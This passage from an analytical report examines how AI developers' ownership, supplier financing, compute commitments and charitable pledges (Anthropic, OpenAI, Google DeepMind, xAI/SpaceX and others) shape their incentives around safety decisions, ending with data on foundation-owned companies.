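| Buyer | Paid for shares | What it supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $10 billion | Cloud computing and its own AI chips |
| NVIDIA | $10 billion | AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | AI chips |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Leased computing equipment, for about $125.2 billion over five years |
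| Microsoft | $1 billion | Cloud computing, for at least $47.2 billion through June 2033 |
| Micron | $1 billion | Memory that AI chips need |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | Its parent, TSMC, manufactures AI chips |

The table suggests that these shareholders want different things. Broadcom would lose $500 million on its stock if Anthropic's share price halved, but about $25 billion if Anthropic stopped paying rent for a year. That puts it in a position much closer to a lender's, with little to gain from a gamble on enormous growth. Amazon has a huge stake, so it has good reason to want the growth as well as the rent.

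### Financing that arrives in stages

Some of the suppliers' money comes only when Anthropic meets targets for adding computing capacity. AMD agreed in July to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed its chips. AMD's $2.5 billion purchase at the listing counts toward that total. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes a similar arrangement with Amazon, which will provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as computing capacity reaches agreed levels. Anthropic could meet targets like these while keeping a finished model off the market for as long as it liked.

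Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google had committed $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic reached milestones. The prospectus describes a further $20 billion, available until December 2030. Some of the conditions depend on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the money if revenue falls short. After Google bought its $10 billion of shares at the listing, $10 billion of this financing remained.

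A revenue test is relevant to safety decisions because Anthropic would be most likely to miss it after holding back a product, which is also when it would most want the cash. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past, and it had drawn none of the money by the end of June.

Under an agreement for up to $42 billion, Broadcom lets Anthropic issue it notes instead of making quarterly payments on leased equipment. Rijo found that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a contractual "Breach Period", and that the interest is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic left $10 billion of notes unpaid for five years, the debt would grow to about $15.6 billion at the lower rate and $19 billion at the higher one.

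Outside lenders put up still more, with a supplier standing behind them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces $34.5 billion of debt that pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. The steps are these:

1. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, in about 16 stages, as racks of chips go into service.
2. It buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
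3. Anthropic's rent repays the investors.
4. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it covers much of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%, partly because the lenders without Broadcom's support are also repaid last. Google gives comparable support to the data centers that house the chips.

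A supplier's power would be greatest at the fourth step, because an AI developer that missed its rent could lose the machines it runs on. That gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep its income high enough to pay, even if Broadcom never asks for anything.

### Could Anthropic afford to delay a model?

Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing. The firmest are minimum payments to the three big cloud companies, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts Google's minimum at $121.3 billion, Amazon's at $110 billion and Microsoft's at $44.9 billion (the final prospectus raised Microsoft's figure slightly). Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach.

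Anthropic has committed to billions in compute spending, but its customers have made no similar commitments to Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with fixed minimums, which would spread the risk a little.

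About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, or $5.9 billion a month. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. At that rate, all of its revenue would not quite cover the commitments, even before it paid any staff.

If Anthropic finished a model that would add $3 billion a month to sales, then held it back for six months because of a worrying test result, it would lose $18 billion in sales. A company that bought computing as needed could cut its spending during the delay, but Anthropic would still owe about $35 billion for computing over those months.

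Anthropic could still pay its bills. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, for a total of $248 billion. The delay would therefore cost about 7% of its cash. Even if Google also deferred its last $10 billion, Anthropic would be in no danger of missing a payment. The fixed bills also have a small benefit, because Anthropic can run more safety tests at little extra cost on computers it has paid for but isn't using to serve customers.

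A long slowdown would be harder to afford. The $248 billion covers only 28% of the $900 billion. The remaining $650 billion or so equals nearly ten years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic has to grow or find new investors. The contracts leave room to pause for some months before one release, but very little room to stop growing, which is the decision Anthropic would face if it came to think the whole field was moving too fast.

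Some of the total is less firm than it looks. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of the arrangements depend on a supplier's own financing, facilities or approvals, or allow early termination. Anthropic starts paying the cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity. It also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic wanted to slow down, it could start by cancelling that agreement, which would save up to $3.1 billion a month.

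The same clause lets SpaceXAI, which makes competing models, end the agreement. Cape Fear Advisors observed that SpaceXAI could do so before the replacement capacity arrives.

### Do rival suppliers cancel each other out?

Anthropic has spread its business across several companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity with Amazon, another five with Google and Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's data centers. It sells Claude through all three of the largest cloud platforms. It also plans data centers of its own, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI has also diversified since it stopped depending on Azure.

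This weakens each supplier's leverage. If Google threatened to withhold financing unless Anthropic released a model, Anthropic could turn to Amazon, which would welcome the business. Google would also be risking its $147 billion stake and at least $121.3 billion of sales. Lenders are also willing to provide financing. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth at the leading labs.

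Spreading the contracts across five rival suppliers still leaves Anthropic with a very large total bill. All five suppliers earn more when Anthropic uses more computing, and none gains if it decides to stay small. Competition also pushes Anthropic to hurry. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, because it expects to lose to competitors if it does. That would be true even if it owned every chip it used.

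There is no public evidence that Amazon, Google or any other supplier has used its contracts to influence a safety decision at Anthropic. Zinner notes more generally that having contractual rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to apply pressure. Suppliers may never need to, since Anthropic's managers already know what the company owes.

Outsiders would have trouble detecting such pressure. Anthropic published the financing contracts with its prospectus, but Rijo reports that it blacked out large parts, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity levels tied to Amazon's. Anthropic's shareholders therefore can't work out how long a delay would have to last before Google could withhold its $10 billion.

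## What do promises to give shares away achieve?

Anthropic has a strong reason to keep growing because it has bills to pay, but charities may receive much of the wealth that growth creates. The company says it will devote roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). OpenAI's nonprofit has a $25 billion giving programme. Both promises concern stock that already has a price, whereas an older proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise to give away part of the profits that none of them has yet earned.

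### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that no company could earn without a breakthrough that transformed the economy. Companies would sign while such profits were still a remote possibility.

The amount owed depends on a company's annual profit as a share of the whole world's output. As with income tax, each further slice of profit carries a higher rate:

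| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Portion of that slice the company donates |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The paper's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

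World output is now very roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $120 billion. Anthropic's entire revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is about $67 billion a year. A company with $300 billion of profit would owe only $1.8 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately set the rate low so that companies approaching a windfall would owe small sums, which would show that they meant to pay and test whether the clause worked.

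A promise to give away half a trillion dollars may be compatible with directors' duty to their company, because American courts give directors wide latitude over donations and judge a decision by what they knew when they made it. The paper estimates the expected cost for a company that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onward. It arrives at about $649 million in present value, some 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. (Discounting at exactly 10% a year gives closer to $980 million, which hardly affects the argument.) Stock options are a precedent for commitments that may end up costing far more than they were expected to. Mark Zuckerberg made more than $5.3 billion from options that Facebook granted him in 2005, when the company was worth around $100 million. Paying him $5.3 billion in 2005 would have been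 absurd, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

This defence weakens as the profits get closer. If a company saw a 10% chance of owing the same sum, starting in ten years, the expected cost today would be about $188 billion. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have more freedom to give money away, but they would still have to explain that figure to shareholders. Such a promise would have been much easier to sign in 2019 than it is now.

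One objection is that governments should tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and suggest releasing companies from the clause if it and taxes together became too heavy a burden. They argue that the clause would be quicker, because it needs the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority, and better able to help people in other countries. *Democratising AI* (2023) also treats the clause as a middle way, in case taxes prove inadequate to deal with monopoly profits at a few large developers.

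Companies might also avoid the payments through loopholes or accounting tricks, and O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting would solve only part of that problem. Even without tricks, an AI company that keeps spending its income on computing could report little profit and owe nothing while its shares become enormously valuable. Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments suggest it could keep spending this way for years.

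No AI developer appears to have adopted the clause, although O'Keefe listed an OpenAI contact address on the paper. OpenAI's profit caps were the closest equivalent. They went further in one respect, because all profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, while the clause never takes more than half of any bracket of profit.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. The Fund's 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, were worth $70 billion at the $83 offer price and about $75 billion at the November 20 closing price that Zinner reports.

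According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), work that helps both the public and the business, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, stays in the company. The Fund is for other things, such as large gifts to existing charities or direct payments to groups of people. Anthropic gives the example of workers harmed by AI. It has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem, and thinks bolder measures may be necessary.

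The Fund's stake can grow. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline, the board may add another 2% of the shares. This table assumes an invented baseline of $1 trillion, with each step 50% above the last:

| Anthropic's value | Fund's stake | Value of the stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | 5% | $50 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 7% | $105 billion |
| $2.25 trillion | 9% | $203 billion |
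| $3.38 trillion | 11% | $371 billion |

In the table, the company's value rises 3.4 times and the Fund's rises 7.4 times, so the Fund gains disproportionately from rapid growth. But Anthropic's board can decline to add the shares, whereas a company that had signed the Windfall Clause would have to pay.

It is less clear who will decide on the Fund's gifts. The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic said it chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, and promised not to use the Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund or who would receive the money. As the sole owner, Anthropic presumably has the final say unless the Fund's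 rules give it to someone else. There is no public sign yet of a spending timetable or a first grant.

So far, Anthropic has moved 5% of its stock to an LLC it owns. A charity would have to keep the shares for charitable purposes, and a state attorney general could sue if it didn't. No official supervises an LLC in this way. The commitment will become much firmer once the Fund gives shares to someone Anthropic doesn't control.

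### What the OpenAI Foundation has spent

The OpenAI Foundation is a separate charity, so the public can see more of its finances. Its latest tax filing, which the New York Times obtained, shows assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion was OpenAI stock, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares, presumably its warrant. The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

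OpenAI announced the $25 billion programme along with the recapitalization. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an AI-written Chinese finance column, describes the programme's two areas. The first is health, including open datasets and money for scientists. The second is technical protection for services that come to depend on AI, such as electricity and banking, modelled on the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. The OpenAI Foundation's home page now lists civil society and philanthropy as a third priority, but gives no amounts or dates for any of the three.

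Its giving has grown quickly from a very small base:

| Period | Grants |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | About $7.6 million |
| 2025 | About $41 million |
| Eight months to early December 2026 | $1 billion approved, several hundred million dollars of it paid |

The last row comes from 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news report on the same filing. The 2025 grants equal only 0.02% of the year-end assets, but the Foundation had held its new stock for just two months by then. The later pace of about $1.5 billion a year is a fairer test, and at that rate the $25 billion would last nearly 17 years. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be about $8.4 billion on $167 billion.

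Almost all the 2025 money, $40.5 million, went to 208 American nonprofits through the People-First AI Fund. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced a second round in October, with $50 million for 163 local groups. These grants are unrestricted, and the recipients can use any company's AI tools or none. That matters because a charity that owns a fifth of an AI company could easily use its grants to find customers for that company.

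As at any charity, the Foundation's board has the final say on grants, and most of its directors have also sat on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, so it now has at least one member well placed to judge grants for safety work.

### What founders and staff have pledged

Anthropic's seven controlling founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, or about $111 billion at the offer price, which is more than the Public Benefit Fund holds. Each would give away $15.9 billion and keep $4 billion, and together they would still control the company.

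The pledge by Anthropic's founders probably has little legal force. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a named charity, especially if the charity has relied on it. But Lichtenberg and Associated Press describe the pledge without naming a recipient or deadline, so it is hard to see who could sue if a founder changed their mind. Breaking it would still be embarrassing. Fortune (2026) reported that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said the founders regard philanthropy as part of how the company should be run.

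Anthropic's staff can also pledge stock, and the company matches their gifts with more stock. About half of employees take part. Anthropic hasn't broken down the 20% it says will serve the public, but the Fund accounts for 5 percentage points and the founders' pledge for about 8. That leaves roughly 7 points, worth about $98 billion at the offer price, for staff gifts and the match.

An estimate on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives some support for that figure. It put the stock that staff had already committed to charity at $20 billion to $40 billion, or 6% to 11% of the company, when Anthropic was worth about $350 billion.

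Longterm Wiki's figure concerns donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. A donor who puts shares into one gets an immediate tax deduction and can't take the shares back, but can later advise the sponsor on where to send the money. The wiki lists the lack of a minimum payout as a drawback. A donor could therefore fully keep a promise to give while working charities wait decades for the money.

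A donor who gives shares away before the company goes public can no longer back out, while a founder who has only pledged shares can still change their mind. Giving early usually brings a smaller tax deduction, because the stock doesn't yet have a full market price.

### Do gifts change how a company acts?

All these promises change who gets the money, but it is less clear that they make a company more careful. The Windfall Clause was not meant to do that, since O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories to "always have an incentive to earn more profits". Even at the top rate, a company would keep half of every extra dollar. This would make the clause easier for investors to accept than a profit cap, but also less effective at discouraging dangerous risks.

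The best argument that giving does affect conduct concerns the founders. People who won't keep the money have less reason to chase it. Suppose a safety delay would cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, or about $2 billion on one founder's stock. A founder who has promised away 80% bears only $400 million of that personally. But the rest falls on the charities, so the effect on the founder's judgement depends on how much the founder cares about them:

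| What $1 for charity is worth to the founder | Loss the founder feels from the delay |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | $400 million |
| 50 cents | $1.2 billion |
| $1 | $2 billion |

The pledge does most to restrain founders who care nothing for charity, but they are unlikely to make it. A founder who values charity highly still feels the full loss when the company forgoes profit, and can also tell themselves that the profit will save lives. Such a founder may want a second $4 billion more than a selfish one would, because the money could do far more through a vaccination programme than it could for one person.

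Generous people probably also care more about the people an unsafe model might hurt, so they would be more careful even without a pledge. The pledge is therefore more useful as evidence of the founders' character than as a check on their behaviour. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether founders who pledge their wealth take fewer risks.

Charities that own stock have a similar conflict. The same 10% fall would cost Anthropic's Fund about $7 billion, but the Fund has no votes, so its losses affect the company's decisions only if Anthropic's directors take them into account. The OpenAI Foundation would lose $19 billion from a 10% fall in OpenAI's value. Because its board also controls the company, its endowment can affect safety decisions more than the Fund's can.

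Groups that hope for future gifts also have an interest in the share price. If much of the money for AI safety research comes from Anthropic stock, some researchers may hesitate to criticise the company or support laws that would hurt its profits, even if Anthropic never threatens anyone.

Some giving also helps the business directly. Fortune reported that Anthropic's Claude Corps, which places paid fellows with at least 400 organisations, gives each organisation $10,000 and free credits to use Claude. The organisations may benefit a good deal, but they will also learn to use Anthropic's product rather than a rival's.

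Public benefit is much harder to measure than profit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and might not ask the right questions about how to measure that. Outsiders can at least add up a company's gifts, whatever its staff believe about their work. But a company could give away $70 billion and still release a dangerous model, so the total is poor evidence that it is keeping a promise to develop AI safely.

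### Selling early

A charity can remove its financial interest in the share price by selling its stock and investing the money elsewhere. If the OpenAI Foundation sold half its stake, it would still choose OpenAI's directors, but a 10% fall in the share price would cost it $9.5 billion instead of $19 billion.

Selling early can mean missing later gains, though. If the Foundation had sold half its stock at the recapitalization for $65 billion, it would have missed about $30 billion of gains by the following spring, less whatever it earned on the proceeds. Large holders also can't sell quickly. The Foundation's $190 billion stake is more than twice the size of Anthropic's record IPO, and OpenAI's shares aren't listed yet.

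It makes sense for a charity to keep AI stock for some purposes. If AI puts many people out of work, companies like Anthropic will probably be worth a lot just when those people need help, so the stock suits a fund for displaced workers. It does not suit a fund meant to help after an AI disaster, because the disaster might wipe out the value of the developer's shares.

Anthropic's Fund can make a reasonable case for keeping some of its stock, since it has no vote on how the company behaves. The OpenAI Foundation has more reason to sell. Its spending plans alone will not reduce its exposure much, because after selling $25 billion of stock it would still lose about $16.5 billion if the stock fell 10%. To bring that loss below $5 billion, it would have to sell nearly three-quarters of its stake.

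## What happens to a mission under ordinary ownership?

Most AI developers have no charity or trust above their directors. A parent company or a founder holds the votes, usually along with much of the stock. These developers still announce missions, and some of their promises have been very specific. When Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it promised never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, the family of models that Google DeepMind builds, for classified work.

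### What DeepMind asked for

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought the company for $600 million. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had enough cash to stay independent but wanted Google's money and computers, and spent much of 2013 negotiating to get them without losing control.

Besides the military pledge, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave control of any AGI that DeepMind built to an Ethics Board, which reportedly included all three DeepMind founders. Google would thus own all of DeepMind's profits without controlling what could be its most valuable product.

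Hodson's source said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, but neither company published it, so outsiders couldn't tell how it defined AGI or who could sue. A likely weakness was that Google, as DeepMind's sole owner, could replace its directors. If Google had broken the agreement, people it could dismiss would have decided whether DeepMind went to court. The founders would have been safer if they had signed in their own names, but it is unclear whether they did.

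An early test came in health care. Suleyman wrote in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts or services. In November 2018, Google absorbed DeepMind's health division, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent. DeepMind may have kept its promise about data in that narrow sense, but it would no longer run the service.

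The founders also spent years asking Google's parent, Alphabet, for a more independent legal form. Their proposals included a partial spin-off and a structure that nonprofits use, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

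Money was probably the main reason. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, when it billed other Alphabet companies only £54 million for its services. An independent DeepMind would have had to raise that much from someone else every year, and Alphabet would have paid for seven years of research and then given up control of the results.

DeepMind had also lost a protector in Larry Page, Google's co-founder, whom Hodson described as a sympathiser at the highest level. Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, sixteen months before the talks ended. DeepMind's freedom had depended partly on the goodwill of an executive who could leave, though Page might also have refused a nonprofit structure.

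### The end of the weapons ban

The military pledge lasted longer, partly because Google's staff defended it. In 2018, employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google chose not to renew it (Fortune, 2026). Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Turner points out in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Hassabis co-wrote the February 2025 post announcing new principles without either ban.

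In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis whether he had compromised. Hassabis said no, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and that freely available models had made much of the technology a commodity. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, because the test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

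Turner, a former research scientist at the company, replies that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. That seems right. Hassabis's reasons may be good, but a flat ban is useful only if it holds even when someone has good reasons to drop it. Outsiders can't predict what Google will refuse to do from a promise to weigh benefits against harms.

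The 2026 agreement allows the Pentagon "all lawful use" of Gemini. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own. The contract states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, and Turner considers the restrictions non-binding.

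Anthropic had refused two months earlier to drop its limits on such uses, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. But OpenAI, which a charity controls, also signed a Pentagon deal, so Anthropic's refusal doesn't show that unusual ownership keeps a company to its commitments.

Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the agreement, but this time the leadership did not give way. Turner had concluded months earlier that mass protest would fail and that only a few irreplaceable people could change the decision. He drafted 25 pages of contract terms and proposed a review body of seven senior staff. Managers could have overruled this body, but they would have had to disclose doing so to the company's AI employees each year. Hassabis passed the proposal to policy staff, who by Turner's account never evaluated it. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military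 Work* (2026) reported that the agreement was an amendment to an existing contract.

Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026, it left a $100 million contest to build technology for drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The Next Web took this to mean that Google distinguishes between selling general access to its models and building particular weapons, though it doubted the distinction would mean much on classified networks. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, and the public learned of the ethical objection only because Bloomberg saw internal records.

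Google has since tightened its control over the laboratory. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Reuters reported that Hassabis would study the effects of AGI on society and have few direct reports, and that a source expected Gemini to become more product-oriented. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), engineers said the rest of Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy, according to Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), which also reported that Google's best released model trailed those of at least five rivals. A parent company has the most reason to take charge when its laboratory falls behind, and the temptation to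 cut corners on safety is also greatest then.

Google's ownership has protected DeepMind from some pressures. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) noted that being sold to Google gave DeepMind a parent with abundant cash, which OpenAI and Anthropic lack. DeepMind has never had to promise investors a restructuring or a refund. It has to satisfy only Google, but Google can change any of its plans.

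### From xAI to SpaceX

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's counterpart to Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC). Its stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. This wording is close to the standard statutory language and would suit a business in any industry. The Decoder also reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report.

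xAI had dropped the status by May 9, 2024, according to Nevada records that CNBC reported on the following year. It apparently made no announcement. Musk had sued OpenAI that February for abandoning its charitable purpose. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies organised as public benefit corporations.

xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller each time, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both as deals between companies "under common control".

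SpaceX, a Texas corporation, listed its shares in June 2026. Elon Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* put his share at about 82.4% after the offering, or 82.3% if the banks used their option to buy extra shares.

Musk's control has two sources. Each Class B share carries ten votes, while each Class A share, the kind the public bought, carries one. Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors by themselves for as long as a single Class B share exists, as the Council of Institutional Investors, or CII (2026), pointed out in a letter to the company. This table shows the effect for an imaginary founder who owns all the Class B shares and no others:

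| Founder's part of all shares | Founder's votes | Directors the founder is sure to elect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 81% | All |
| 10% | 53% | All |
| 5% | 34% | A majority |
| 1% | 9% | A majority |

The Council of Institutional Investors objected that buyers of SpaceX's Class A stock would have "little or no voice" in how the company is run, even as their economic stake grew. Anthropic's founders, by comparison, can fill only three of seven board seats.

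The arrangement frees Musk from shareholder control but doesn't commit him to any particular course. Nobody could remove him for holding back a new version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, for a year, or for releasing one that his own engineers thought dangerous. SpaceX's satellite business could help pay for either decision. It made an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion in 2025, while the AI business lost $1.2 billion, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*.

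SpaceX does tie Musk's pay to one mission. Semafor reported that he will receive another billion shares, worth $135 billion at the offer price, if the company puts a colony of a million people on Mars. Outsiders could easily check whether SpaceX had met that goal, unlike the goals of most AI missions, but the award gives Musk no particular reason to be careful with AI.

### Two laboratories built around their founders

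Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company said at launch that it would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model left safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", but its launch statement did not explain how its ownership would provide that insulation. Investors had valued the company at $32 billion by April 2025, before it had released anything, and they presumably expect a return eventually.

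In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, because the work could take a long time and because it is valuable for people to see powerful AI in use. He may well be right, and a gradual release could be safer. But the launch statement had presented freedom from product cycles as a central protection, and the company had made no public commitment that would stop its founder from giving up that freedom.

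DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, grew out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and the fund's profits paid for its early models. Liang told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money, since its problem was getting advanced chips, and that it would keep releasing its models openly. A laboratory with no outside investors can keep such a promise for as long as its owner is willing to pay for it. But Liang made the promise in an interview, and users of the models would have no claim against DeepSeek if he changed his mind.

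### Is an ordinary company at least clearer?

Some scholars think a company with a single aim is easier to hold to account. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that managers who must serve several goals cannot make a reasoned decision without a rule for trading one off against another. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued in 2020 that leaders who claim to serve everyone become harder for shareholders to discipline, and that their promises can weaken support for laws that would protect the public better.

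The argument applies to AI. Anthropic's directors could defend an early release by saying the mission requires Anthropic to stay at the frontier, and a late one by saying it requires caution. If a company cares only about profit, a regulator can estimate how much it would earn from an early release and set a penalty above that amount. Customers who distrust the company can buy elsewhere, and investors know it will pursue profit. According to Fortune, Altman conceded in 2025 that an ordinary structure might make fundraising simpler for OpenAI.

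DeepMind and xAI provide some evidence for this view. DeepMind's Ethics Board may have reassured people who had no way to check what it could do, and xAI's benefit status misled the press for a year after it ended. But both companies have ordinary ownership, which didn't stop them from making vague or unreliable promises. The argument favours companies that promise nothing beyond profit, and leading AI developers rarely present themselves that way.

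Clarity about profit protects the public only if someone can make harm expensive enough. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn $20 billion by releasing a model early, and the law makes it pay for all the damage it causes. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth:

| Damage if the release goes wrong | Chance | Average harm to the public | Average cost to shareholders | Does an early release pay? |
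| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 billion | 10% | $30 billion | $30 billion | No |
| $10 trillion | 1% | $100 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

The penalty works for the smaller accident but fails for the catastrophe, because the company would go bankrupt before it had paid. A PBC has the same limit on what it can pay, but its directors may at least consider the other $90 billion when they decide. Regulators could close the gap by banning or inspecting releases instead of fining companies afterwards. That requires legislation, but Axios reported that Congress had stalled on military AI when Google signed with the Pentagon.

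Customers don't always push for caution either. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Gemini, and Google agreed.

A company whose founder holds a majority of the votes can resist such demands more firmly than one that answers to the market, but only while the founder wants to. Musk helped start OpenAI as a charity and created xAI as a benefit corporation, then let that status lapse after about fourteen months. Hassabis signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018 and helped remove Google's ban on weapons work seven years later.

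Organisations with charities or trusts in their structure also reverse commitments, as OpenAI did with its profit caps. But two state attorneys general had to agree to OpenAI's change first, and they insisted that the nonprofit keep control. xAI didn't need the agreement of any comparable outside body to drop its status as a benefit corporation, and few people noticed the change for a year.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed the same weapons pledge as Hassabis. In August 2026 he left Google after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, which Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes as an independent public benefit corporation. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and be its cloud provider, so the company will depend partly on Google, but Google won't wholly own it the way it owns DeepMind.

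## Does the form of ownership change what a company does?

Outside AI, foundation-owned companies tend to last longer than others. Hospitals that gave up nonprofit status made more money without measurable harm to patients, and technology companies with unequal voting rights have done well for their shareholders. These findings come from studies of hundreds or thousands of organisations, but only two leading AI developers have a charity or trust that chooses directors. Both have kept some expensive promises and weakened others.

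### Companies that foundations own

Danish founders often leave their company to an industrial foundation, a self-governing nonprofit whose main job is to keep the company going. Foundations also own Bosch in Germany and Rolex in Switzerland. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012:

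| Measure | Foundation-owned | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of assets paid for with owners' money, not debt | 52% | 42% |
| Closed or merged into another company | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Long-term thinking, scored from 0 to 1 on nine accounting measures | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Chance of lasting more than 40 years | 30% | 10% |

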